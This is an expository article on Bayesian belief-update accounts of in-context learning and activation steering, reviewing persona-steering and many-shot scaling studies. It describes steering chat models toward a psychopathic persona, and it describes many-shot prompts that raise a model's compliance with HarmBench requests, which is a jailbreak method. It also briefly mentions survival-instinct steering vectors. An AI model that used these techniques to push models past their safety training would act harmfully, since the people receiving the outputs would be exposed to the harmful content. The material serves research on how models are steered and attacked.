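# Bayesian belief-update accounts of in-context learning and activation steering

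## Latent concepts, demonstrations and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In-context learning and activation steering both change what the model writes without retraining it. In in-context learning, the user puts worked question-and-answer examples, called demonstrations or shots, before the real question in the prompt. In activation steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Bayesian belief-update accounts treat both methods as changing the same quantity, the probability that the model gives to a latent concept, which is an unobserved variable behind the text, such as the task at hand. A latent concept that describes a character whose answers the model gives is called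 a persona.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, "Is the following statement something you would say?" A statement followed, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get one's way, and the model answered Yes or No. It initially gave a low probability to the answer a psychopath would give. The researchers raised that probability with in-context learning, by filling the prompt with up to 128 exchanges of the same form, each with the psychopath's answer. They also raised it with activation steering, by adding a vector at layer 12 of the network without changing the prompt.

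The persona answers "Yes" to half of the statements in these datasets and "No" to the other half, so a model that had only learned to say "Yes" would match it just half the time. The experimenters read the probabilities of the two words directly from the model's output. They chose personas for which they expected both methods to work, with a low starting probability that rose to nearly 100 percent after at most 128 demonstrations, so this is a favorable case.

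A steering vector can reproduce some of the effects of demonstrations, but the two may not change the model in the same way. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026), the vector is the average displacement that a few-shot context causes in the activations. Adding it back steers the output, and in the small model gemma-2-2B a larger multiplier made it more effective. Displacements from lists with no token in common were also more similar when the lists shared a concept. However, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that a vector can induce the right behavior without capturing everything the demonstrations did. Bayes' rule separates the prior from the evidence that updates it, so one can ask which of the two each method acts on.

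### Inferring a concept from a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed the Bayesian reading of demonstrations in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so. They wanted to explain why GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after reading that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Nobody had explicitly trained the model to learn from lists of examples, and ordinary text seldom looks like such a list.

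The explanation starts with the pretraining data. It assumes that each document is generated by a single latent concept, drawn at random from a prior distribution. In the mathematical version, the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The running example is the Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Recognizing a biography helps a reader, or a network in training, predict what sort of word comes next. Because one concept governs the whole document, a network that infers it from the opening sentences predicts the later tokens better. Training for next-token prediction therefore pushes the network toward inferring concepts, even though no one labels them.

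When such a network meets a prompt, its prediction is an average over concepts:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the sum runs over the latent concepts c. Each term is the probability of the answer under one concept, p(y|c), weighted by the probability of that concept given the prompt, p(c|x).

Ignoring prior probabilities, a wrong concept's weight in the sum, relative to the concept that produced the demonstrations, is exp(n·r). Here n is the number of demonstrations, and r is the log of the ratio of the text's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the right one, averaged over the demonstrations. If r settles below zero, this weight shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the right concept comes to dominate. With r = −0.5, the weight is about 0.08 after five demonstrations and less than 0.0001 after twenty.

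Prompts differ from natural documents, though. In a biography, "Mahatma Gandhi" almost never comes directly after "German", and every join between demonstrations adds misleading evidence of this kind. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still becomes the optimal one as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the information each demonstration gives about the concept outweighs the error from the joins, which is why longer demonstrations help.

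The proof assumes that the network matches the pretraining distribution exactly and that the concept behind the demonstrations belongs to the family that generated the pretraining data. Xie and colleagues tested the second assumption with GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents from five concepts. Small networks trained on it answered more accurately as the number and length of the demonstrations increased. A network pretrained on only one concept gained nothing from demonstrations, and in-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. In this setting, then, demonstrations select a concept the network already has rather than teach it a new one.

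In the GINC experiments, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, similar to what other researchers had found for GPT-3. This is hard to explain if demonstrations count as independent pieces of evidence, because their order would then make no difference. Bigelow and colleagues average their results across 100 random sequences at each number of demonstrations, so their curves describe the average prompt and may fit a particular one poorly.

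*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to include characters among the latent concepts, which the theorem itself does not mention. It argues that a network must model who is talking to continue a story, a speech or a forum thread well, and that it therefore learns a repertoire of characters in pretraining. Later training as an assistant shifts probability among them. In the model's formal statement, the result is still a distribution over characters, which the text of a conversation can narrow further. Marks and his coauthors say they are unsure how complete this picture is. If it is roughly right, the psychopath of the Yes/No questions is one of the candidates for c before the first demonstration.

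### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

The Yes/No case needs only two candidates: the persona c and its complement c′, which covers every way of answering that does not fit the persona. The prior p(c) is the probability of the persona before the demonstrations. The likelihood p(x|c) is the probability of the demonstrations if the persona is the one answering. The posterior p(c|x) is the probability of the persona once the demonstrations are in. Bayes' rule is easiest to handle in odds, the probability of c divided by the probability of c′:

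p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The last factor is the Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the log Bayes factor. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), converts log-odds z back into a probability. Suppose that the persona starts at 5 percent and that the demonstrations are 60 times as probable under the persona as under its complement:

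- Prior: odds 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, log-odds −2.94
- Evidence: Bayes factor 60, log Bayes factor +4.09
- Posterior: log-odds −2.94 + 4.09 = 1.15, and σ(1.15) = 0.76

Prior log-odds of 1.15 with no demonstrations would also have given a probability of 0.76. Much of the difficulty in testing these accounts is that the final probability alone cannot show which of the two terms changed.

With these definitions, positive log-odds favor the persona, negative log-odds favor its complement, and zero means even odds. Bigelow and colleagues switch between two sign conventions. They first write the belief as σ(log-odds) and later put a minus sign inside the function. With the standard logistic function, that minus sign would make each further demonstration lower the belief. One of their appendices instead uses the mirror image, 1/(1+e^z), so the minus signs cancel there. In their final formula, more demonstrations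 raise the log-odds, which agrees with the definitions above.

Bigelow and colleagues set the probability of the persona-consistent answer equal to the probability of the persona. This is exact only if the persona always gives that answer and its complement never does. If the persona gave it 95 percent of the time and the complement 10 percent, the probability of the answer would range from 0.10 at full belief in the complement to 0.95 at full belief in the persona. A curve that levels off below 1 could therefore reflect full belief in a persona that occasionally gives a different answer.

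### Making and adding a steering vector

At every layer, the network holds a long list of numbers for each token. The layers pass these lists along and add to them in turn, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Steering adds one more vector to that total. The recipe in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, worked out for multiple-choice questions. Each of their questions has two answers, one that shows a behavior and one that shows its opposite. They run the model on the question twice, once with each answer letter attached, and record the activations a at the position of the letter. Then they subtract and average over hundreds of questions:

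d = average of [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Both prompts contain the same question, so subtracting their activations cancels the question's topic and leaves mostly the difference in behavior. The result also includes a difference between letters, because the two prompts end in different letters and the activations always separate by letter as well.

Panickssery and colleagues add the vector, times a multiplier, at one layer and at every token position after the user's prompt while the model writes its reply. They chose the layer by trying all of them with multipliers of −1 and +1. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of answers that express a survival instinct was 0.35 without steering, 0.63 at +1 and 0.28 at −1. For sycophancy, both multipliers lowered the average probability, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at +1 and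 0.56 at −1. A vector computed as a difference of means is therefore not guaranteed to control the behavior it is named after. Large multipliers also degraded the text.

Bigelow and colleagues apply the recipe to the persona questions, with Yes and No in place of the letters. At one layer they replace the activation v with v + m·d, where m is the steering strength. Setting m to zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative m pushes it away from the persona. The best layer was 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 in Gemma-2-9B, while many other layers showed no clear effect. Once the experimenter fixes d and m, the added vector is the same whatever the prompt contains, whereas a demonstration's effect depends on what it shows. This difference is the intuition behind treating steering as a change to the prior.

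### What "belief" means

"Belief" here means p(c|x), which experimenters infer from output probabilities by treating the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona. The term does not imply that the model has experiences.

Researchers often infer confidence this way. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a typical case: a researcher asks a model whether it is true or false that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, finds a probability of 75 percent on "True", and concludes that the model is 75 percent confident. They argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally. They consider it plausible but unsettled that models have degrees of confidence at all, and add that the usual techniques may fail to track them even if they exist. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria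 that an internal representation must meet before it is fruitful to call it a belief, and leaves open whether language models contain any such representation. The belief-update account requires only a probability that changes as Bayes' rule prescribes, which an experimenter can check, at least partly, without examining the model's internals.

A model's belief about which persona is answering also differs from that persona's own beliefs. Marks and colleagues think it fraught to attribute beliefs to a language model but sensible to attribute them to the characters in its text. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a character who thinks that life has no meaning, the 0.9 is the model's probability that this character is answering. The 0.9 doesn't determine how firm the model's belief is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish what a belief predicts now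 from how many new observations that prediction is worth.

In Bigelow and colleagues' account, demonstrations supply evidence for a latent concept, and steering shifts that concept's prior probability.

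## Demonstrations as accumulating evidence

Bigelow and colleagues fit a formula called the belief-dynamics model to their persona experiments. In this model, demonstrations change only the log Bayes factor, so the shape of a learning curve depends on how that factor grows with the number of demonstrations, N. Bigelow and colleagues count the labels that each concept fails to predict, then discount the total because they expect a language model to learn less from each further demonstration.

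### Counting mismatched labels

In cognitive psychology, *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) modeled people who learn a category from labeled examples as Bayesian learners choosing among logical rules. The model allows a small probability that any example is an outlier the learner should ignore, because otherwise a single mislabeled object would permanently eliminate the correct rule. As a result, a rule's likelihood falls exponentially with the number of examples it misclassifies.

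Bigelow and colleagues put a persona in the place of the rule and Yes/No answers in the place of the category labels. If each mismatch costs a concept an amount k of log-likelihood, then

log p(x|c) = −k × (number of labels that c fails to predict)

Every label in the prompts is the persona's answer. The persona c predicts all N labels correctly, so its log-likelihood is 0. The complement c′ is assumed to get all N wrong, so its log-likelihood is −kN. The log Bayes factor is the difference, kN, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of c over c′ by e^k.

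The size of k depends on the ratio of the rates at which the two concepts produce the demonstrated answer. With the rates used earlier, 95 percent for the persona and 10 percent for its complement, k = log(0.95/0.10) = 2.25. A persona that starts at log-odds of −4, a probability of 1.8 percent, then becomes more probable than its complement at the second demonstration. If the complement gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, k would be 0.46 and the persona would need nine demonstrations. With a smaller k, the probability rises over more demonstrations, but the log-odds still increase linearly.

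The belief-dynamics model equates the probability of the persona's answer with the probability of the persona, which is hard to reconcile with a finite k. Equating them requires that the complement never give that answer, and a single demonstration would then prove the persona. In effect, the model weighs the demonstrations as if the complement sometimes gave the persona's answer, but predicts the next answer as if it never did.

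### From a power law to a discount

If the log-odds rise linearly with the number of demonstrations, the hundredth demonstration raises them as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues reject this linear relationship because earlier work found that the log-probability of a model's predictions follows a power law in the length of the context. One of their sources, *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), reports that when language models had numerical time series in their context, their prediction loss fell as a power of the context length.

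Such a power law does not show that a model is inferring a concept. *Context parroting* (2025) finds that forecast error also falls as a power law when a procedure only copies from earlier in a chaotic time series. But the derivation needs only the measured regularity, whatever its cause.

It starts with the loss on the nth demonstration, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to its label:

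L(n) = L(∞) + A/n^α

L(∞) is the loss that remains however long the prompt gets, A sets the size of the reducible part, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks. Adding up the reducible part over N demonstrations, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

∫₀ᴺ A/n^α dn = [A/(1−α)] × N^(1−α)

for any α below 1. Bigelow and colleagues divide this total by N, which is the total that the mismatch count gives for the same demonstrations, with k set to 1. The result is a discount factor, γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Multiplying the original count by this factor gives the evidence term:

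log Bayes factor = N × γN^(−α) = γN^(1−α)

With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log Bayes factor is the square root of N. Sixty-four demonstrations then add as much to the log-odds as eight would without discounting. The first adds 1, and the sixty-fourth adds about 0.06.

For prompts with mixed labels, the general formula multiplies the same discount by the difference between the two concepts' mismatches, so adding evenly split demonstrations can lower the log Bayes factor. Ten demonstrations of the persona give a log Bayes factor of √10 = 3.16. If a user adds ten more, five with the persona's answer and five with the opposite one, the difference is still ten, but the discount now depends on twenty demonstrations, and the log Bayes factor falls to 10/√20 = 2.24. Under Bayes' rule with independent examples, the ten additions would cancel and leave the belief unchanged. The persona experiments don't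 test the formula's prediction, because all the labels in a prompt agree.

### The toy-task study behind the discount

The derivation follows Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues' *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), but N counts training steps there. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch and asked which strategy each would learn for using its context.

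In the simplest of the three tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues study, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own mix of ball types, and the network has to predict the next ball. It could do this by memorizing the D urns, weighting each by how well it explains the balls so far, and averaging their predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues call this the memorizing predictor. Their generalizing predictor ignores the training urns and counts the balls in the sequence, adding one to every count so that types that have not yet appeared keep some probability. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule, but the memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training urns, while the generalizing predictor's prior covers every possible urn. The same two strategies exist in the other two tasks, linear regression and classification.

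Networks trained on few tasks came to behave like the memorizing predictor, and networks trained on many tasks came to behave like the generalizing one. Networks trained on an intermediate number first approached the generalizing predictor and later shifted to the memorizing one. As they shifted, they got worse at tasks they had not trained on. Other researchers had already observed this reversal.

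Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change by treating training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two strategies:

log-odds of memorizing over generalizing = γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The complexity estimate comes from compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the compressed size to a fitted power. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the loss term overtakes the penalty and the network switches to memorizing. Storing more urns takes more space, which raises the penalty and delays the switch.

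The formula includes the discount because training uses data inefficiently. An ideal Bayesian learner would use all the information in every sequence, but a neural network's loss falls roughly as a power law, so it learns less from later steps. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace N with an effective number of samples, γN^(1−α). When they removed α, the formula predicted that memorization would take over much too early.

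With the discount, a model with three fitted parameters described the networks well across 72 combinations of task and network settings, each with 11 training runs. In linear regression, its predictions explained an average of 97 percent of the variance in the networks' outputs. In three of the classification settings, however, the researchers got a good fit only after multiplying the generalizing predictor's code size by five, because their measure overstated the complexity of memorizing a few items.

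This success does not carry over directly to prompts. Reading a prompt leaves the network's weights unchanged, so inefficient training cannot explain why the fiftieth demonstration counts for less than the fifth. The cause of the power law in training is also disputed. Most theories trace it to power-law structure in the data, while *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives it from how a network's output function and training loss slow its weight updates. That mechanism has no obvious counterpart in a prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues leave it to future work whether their framework explains sudden changes within a context. The case for applying N^(1−α) to demonstrations has to rest on measurements of prompts.

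### The predicted learning curve

Adding the prior log-odds b and applying the logistic function gives the probability of the persona after N demonstrations, without steering:

p(N) = σ(b + γN^(1−α))

The table uses b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These are round numbers for illustration, not values fitted to any model.

| Demonstrations N | Evidence √N | Log-odds −4 + √N | Probability p(N) |
|---|---|---|---|
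| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.98 |

Bigelow and colleagues predict an S-shaped curve when N^(1−α) is on the horizontal axis, and the choice of axis affects how sudden the learning looks. The probabilities in the table form a symmetrical S when plotted against √N, centered on the crossover point at 16 demonstrations, where the persona becomes more likely than its complement. They rise gradually when plotted against N, by about 3 percentage points per demonstration between 4 and 16 demonstrations and about 2 between 16 and 36. The rise looks much more abrupt on a logarithmic axis, which is common in plots of many-shot learning.

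### Exponential, stretched-exponential and power-law tails

The exponent α matters most near the top of the curve, where the remaining error, 1 − p, is small. Once the log-odds are well above zero, the error is close to e^(−log-odds). What happens to it as N grows depends on how the log-odds grow:

- With α = 0, the log-odds grow in proportion to N, and the error falls exponentially.
- With α between 0 and 1, the error is roughly e^(−b) × e^(−γN^(1−α)). This is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law.
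- If the log-odds grow as A·log N, the error falls in proportion to N^(−A), a power law.

The formula approaches logarithmic growth as α approaches 1. In the derivation, γ equals A/(1−α), so the evidence term is the sum of a constant, A/(1−α), and a growing part, A × (N^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α). As α approaches 1, the growing part approaches A·log N, and adjusting b can cancel the constant. If γ were fixed, the evidence term would stop growing in this limit.

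The next table compares the remaining error for three curves that all start at a probability of 0.018 and reach 0.5 at 16 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations N | Log-odds −4 + N/4 | Log-odds −4 + √N | Log-odds −4 + 1.41·log(1+N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.000006 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 256 | below 10⁻²⁶ | 0.000006 | 0.021 |

At 256 demonstrations, the square-root and logarithmic curves predict probabilities of 0.999994 and 0.979. Both would appear near the top of a plot that runs from 0 to 1, although their errors differ by a factor of more than 3,000. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to plot the error on a logarithmic scale.

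The tails also show that the derivation is inconsistent. It assumes that the loss on each new demonstration falls as a power law, but the loss implied by the final formula does not. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, A is 0.5, so the assumed reducible loss is 0.5/√n, which is 0.06 at n = 64 and 0.03 at n = 256. The final curve gives a loss, −log p(N), of 0.02 at 64 demonstrations and 0.000006 at 256. At 4 demonstrations, the assumed loss is instead the smaller of the two, at 0.25 compared with 2.1 from the curve.

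The discrepancy arises because the derivation turns an accumulated loss into log-odds, which the logistic function then exponentiates. This puts the power law inside an exponential. For the loss to follow a power law throughout, the log-odds would have to grow logarithmically. The power law therefore motivates the term γN^(1−α) but does not imply it, so the term has to be justified by its fit to data.

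### Whether the discount is Bayesian

If the demonstrations are independent given the concept, the probability of the whole prompt under that concept is the product of the probabilities of its demonstrations. The log Bayes factor is then a sum with one term per demonstration, and each term counts in full however many came before it. Ideal updating on independent examples therefore applies no discount, so α = 0.

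A limit on the total loss leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a learner gives the persona a prior probability of 0.018, and the persona predicts every label with certainty. An ideal learner must then give any sequence of the persona's labels a probability of at least 0.018, however long it is, so its total loss can never exceed −log 0.018, or about 4. Under the assumed power law with A = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the total loss reaches about 7 after 64 demonstrations and keeps growing without limit, so a learner with these losses is not choosing ideally between two fixed concepts.

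The restriction to fixed concepts matters because ideal learners can also be slow. In the urn task with two types of ball, if all N balls so far were red, the generalizing predictor assigns a probability of (N+1)/(N+2) to the next ball being red. Its log-odds are log(N+1), and its error falls only as 1/(N+2), because it has to estimate an unknown proportion and a run of red balls never excludes an urn with a few blue ones. A language model that has to estimate how consistently a character answers would be in a similar position. However, this kind of uncertainty produces logarithmic growth in the log-odds, which the formula reaches only in the limit, and it concerns the probability of the next answer rather than the choice between a persona and its complement.

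Correlation between demonstrations is another justification for N^(1−α). Ten rephrasings of the same boast about manipulating people give less evidence about a character than ten unrelated statements, and an ideal learner would discount the repetition. The size of the discount depends on the pattern of correlation. If every pair of demonstrations is equally correlated, the standard correction gives an effective number of N/(1+(N−1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0.1, 64 demonstrations count as about 9, and the effective number never exceeds 10. N^(1−α) has no such limit, and it would suit demonstrations whose correlation fades slowly with the distance between them.

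Bigelow and colleagues draw their demonstrations at random, so neighboring ones have no more in common than distant ones. The prompts themselves therefore cannot produce a correlation that fades with distance. The network might still discount evidence from the demonstrations in a way that suits ordinary documents, where nearby sentences often repeat each other. That would be reasonable given its training, though not ideal for these prompts.

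The justification from limited computation is closest to the approach of Wurgaft and colleagues. They use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response available under a learner's constraints, and they count inefficient use of samples among those constraints. On this basis they cautiously call in-context learning approximately Bayesian. A network of fixed size may likewise be unable to use all the information in a long prompt. But neither group derives α from a specific limit on computation. Both fit it to behavior, so a value above zero measures how far updating falls short of the ideal for independent examples without identifying the cause.

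## How well Bayesian curves fit many-shot data

A learning curve supports the Bayesian account only if a Bayesian formula fits it better than formulas derived without Bayes' rule. Earlier work had found that the loss on a demonstrated behavior falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, even when training had suppressed the behavior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues derived a formula from Bayes' theorem, the Bayesian scaling law, and fitted both kinds of formula to the same curves.

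### Tasks, priors and an efficiency coefficient

The law starts with M tasks. Task m has a prior probability ρₘ and gives the demonstrated example a probability Pₘ. The derivation treats all N demonstrations as copies of one example, so the likelihood of the whole prompt under task m is Pₘ raised to the power N. Weighting each task's prediction by its posterior probability gives the probability of the next example:

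p(N) = Σ ρₘPₘ^(N+1) / Σ ρₘPₘ^N

Real demonstrations contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply the number of demonstrations, N, by a fitted efficiency coefficient, K. With K = 0.5, ten demonstrations count as five.

The formula is easiest to read with two tasks. Let ρ⁺ and P⁺ belong to the task behind the demonstrations, and ρ⁻ and P⁻ to the alternative. The posterior probability of the first task is

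w = ρ⁺(P⁺)^(KN) / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(KN) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(KN)]

Dividing the top and bottom by the first term turns this into a logistic function, w = σ(log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + KN·log(P⁺/P⁻)). The next example has probability P⁺ under the first task and P⁻ under the second, so

p(N) = wP⁺ + (1−w)P⁻ = P⁻ + (P⁺ − P⁻)·σ(log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + KN·log(P⁺/P⁻))

The logistic function's argument contains the prior log-odds and the log Bayes factor. P⁻ and P⁺ are outside the function and set the curve's floor and ceiling, respectively. With ρ⁺ = 0.02, P⁺ = 0.95, P⁻ = 0.10 and K = 0.2, the curve starts at 0.12, passes its midpoint between the eighth and ninth demonstrations, and levels off at 0.95. The belief-dynamics model has no such floor or ceiling.

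The Bayesian scaling law also has no evidence discount α. K rescales N by a constant factor, so the log-odds rise linearly with N. The two formulas can still look alike over a limited range, because a discounted curve approaches 1 slowly and an undiscounted curve with a ceiling just below 1 may fit the same points.

### Fitting and forecasting on synthetic data

Arora and colleagues first used GINC, Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset, with equal shares of data from five hidden Markov models. They trained GPT-2-style networks of 1 to 16 layers, from 8 million to 114 million parameters, using about the same total computation for each. Each test prompt was a list of short sequences from a single hidden Markov model. For each sequence, they recorded the probability of the correct last token. The networks with one or two layers did not learn from the sequences in the prompt, so the averages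 cover only the five larger sizes.

The three rival formulas describe the loss, −log p:

- Power law: A·N^(−r) + B
- Bounded power law: A·(1 + N/s)^(−r) + B
- Logistic law: A / (1 + (N/s)^r) + B

In each, B is the loss that remains after many demonstrations, A scales the part that disappears, and r sets how fast it disappears. Unlike the power law, the other two formulas have a finite value at N = 0, and s marks roughly where their curves bend. Earlier researchers had proposed the bounded power law without deriving it from theory. Arora and colleagues noticed that it levels off at both ends, as a logistic curve does, and then added the logistic law.

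The fit error is the root-mean-square gap between predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability. An error of 0.028 means that predictions are typically off by 2.8 percent of that average, or 0.014 if the average is 0.5.

They also tested three versions of the Bayesian law. The untied version has a separate parameter for the probability that each task gives to each other task's examples. In the main version, each task gives one probability to its own examples and another to all other tasks' examples. In the alternative version, each task's examples have the same probability under every wrong task.

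| Law | Parameters for five tasks | Error, full curve | Error, forecast from first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, main version | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Bayesian, alternative tying | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |
| Power | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |

When the researchers fitted the full curves, the errors barely differed. All these formulas can fit a smooth rise that levels off, so a good fit is little evidence of why the curve has that shape. Forecasting is harder because the formula has to predict data that were not used in the fit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an example from a different kind of curve, performance against training time. A power law fitted to the range from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU hours predicted a final performance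 of 1.0, and one fitted from 5,000 hours predicted 0.74. The actual curve leveled off near 0.65, and a sigmoid predicted 0.645 from both ranges.

The Bayesian law's low forecast error is partly due to simplifying the formula rather than to Bayes' rule. Of the law's three versions, the untied one follows most directly from the theorem, but it made the worst forecasts of all the formulas compared. Error rose roughly with the number of parameters. The formulas with 15 or 16 did best, those with 20 did worse, and the untied version has 31. Forecasts made from five percent of a curve can also rest on very few points. With ten-token sequences, a 1,024-token prompt holds about 93 demonstrations, so the forecast starts from four or five points per task, and a rival law with four parameters per task can fit the noise in them.

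The advantage also disappears quickly as the fit gets more data. Averaging Arora and colleagues' results over the five network sizes gives these forecast errors:

| Share of the curve fitted | Bayesian, main version | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0493 | 0.0621 | 0.1138 | 0.0814 |
| 10% | 0.0439 | 0.0415 | 0.0572 | 0.0611 |
| 20% | 0.0347 | 0.0342 | 0.0356 | 0.0354 |
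| 50% | 0.0295 | 0.0288 | 0.0287 | 0.0286 |

When the laws are fitted to 10 percent of the curve, the power law already has a slightly lower error than the Bayesian law. With half of the curve, the Bayesian law has the largest error, though by a tiny margin. If the networks followed the Bayesian law exactly, more data should not have made the other laws more accurate than it. The law may still be useful for predicting the effect of many demonstrations from only a few.

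### When training moves the prior

The rival formulas have no parameter for a prior, so they cannot distinguish a change in a task's prior probability from a change in how well the network has learned it. Arora and colleagues used the Bayesian law to examine which of these occurs when a network is trained further.

Each synthetic-data network was fine-tuned on text from one of the five hidden Markov models. The amount of fine-tuning ranged from 1 percent to 100 percent of five passes through the pretraining data. Past a certain amount, the fitted prior jumped to the task used for fine-tuning, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning before this happened. The probabilities that the networks gave to the other tasks' own examples also fell, at about the same amount of fine-tuning for every network size. Small amounts of fine-tuning therefore mainly changed the prior, while larger amounts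 also damaged knowledge of the other tasks.

The researchers then tried direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of texts to widen the gap between the probability of the preferred text and the probability of the other text. This lowered P⁺ for every task, including the favored one. The method rewards only the gap, so both probabilities can fall as long as the other text's probability falls further.

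All four laws fitted the networks less well after retraining, with average errors rising from about 0.027 to 0.068–0.070 after fine-tuning and 0.083–0.085 after preference training. The logistic law had the lowest error in both cases. In a second set of networks, equal numbers of training steps left the small ones undertrained, and preference training then raised the average error above 27,000 under every law. A predicted probability can be off by at most 1, so errors that large must come from dividing by averages close to zero. This weakness in the score also affects the results on real language models.

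### Models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Arora and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, all released in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that each filled a context window of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They discarded the last tenth of each curve because many models get worse near the end of the window.

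Two datasets tested reasoning and general knowledge. Three contained Yes/No questions about psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian personas. The sixth, based on HarmBench, measured the probability that a model's reply would begin by complying with a request that a safety-trained model should refuse.

| Law | Average error, six datasets | Average without HarmBench | Psychopathy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
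|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.1628 | 0.0709 | 0.0149 |
| Power | 0.1675 | 0.0699 | 0.0137 |
| Bounded power | 0.1637 | 0.0675 | 0.0120 |
| Logistic | 0.1599 | 0.0675 | 0.0125 |

In the first column, the logistic law fit better than the Bayesian law by a statistically significant margin. The Bayesian law fit better than the other two laws, but the difference was not statistically significant and depends on HarmBench, especially on Gemma 7B, where the Bayesian error was 0.42 and the power-law error 0.63. HarmBench errors are large for every law. Without that dataset, the Bayesian law has the highest average error of the four.

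The last column matters most for the persona account, because Bigelow and colleagues used the same model and question format. All four laws miss by less than 2 percent of the average probability there, so a plot of any one of them would look convincing. These errors also come from fits to full curves, which hardly separated the laws on synthetic data. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how the models behave, but they do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian learners.

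### Many-shot studies from 2025 and 2026

Comparing a network directly with an ideal learner can avoid the problem of similar curves. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, made this comparison with small GPT-2-style networks trained to predict the values of functions from noisy examples. The functions were sums of varying numbers of sine and cosine terms, and the researchers could calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction exactly. The networks needed at most 10 percent more demonstrations than the optimal learner to reach easy accuracy targets, but about 45 percent more to reach the hardest ones. Their error continued to fall with more demonstrations, but the gap between their predictions and the optimal ones stopped shrinking after the first few.

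A smoothly improving curve can therefore come from a learner that uses later evidence poorly. This fits the idea behind the evidence discount, though not its particular form. Joo and Klabjan believe the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the gap from the optimum never closes, so it explains the gap's consequences better than its cause.

Non-Bayesian formulas can also predict real models' performance well. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) gave versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, up to 511 demonstrations. Their formula has no prior or latent concept. It multiplies a term for training computation by one for context length, 1 − exp(−B·(length/c)^β), and applies a penalty when the prompt exceeds the model's limit. When they fitted it only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, its average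 error on longer prompts was 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense questions and 0.006 for translation, on scores from 0 to 1.

For arithmetic, the fitted β was 0.56, so the shortfall from the ceiling shrinks as a stretched exponential. The belief-dynamics model has the same kind of tail, with 1 − α in place of β. A stretched exponential in many-shot data would therefore not show that Bayesian updating produced it.

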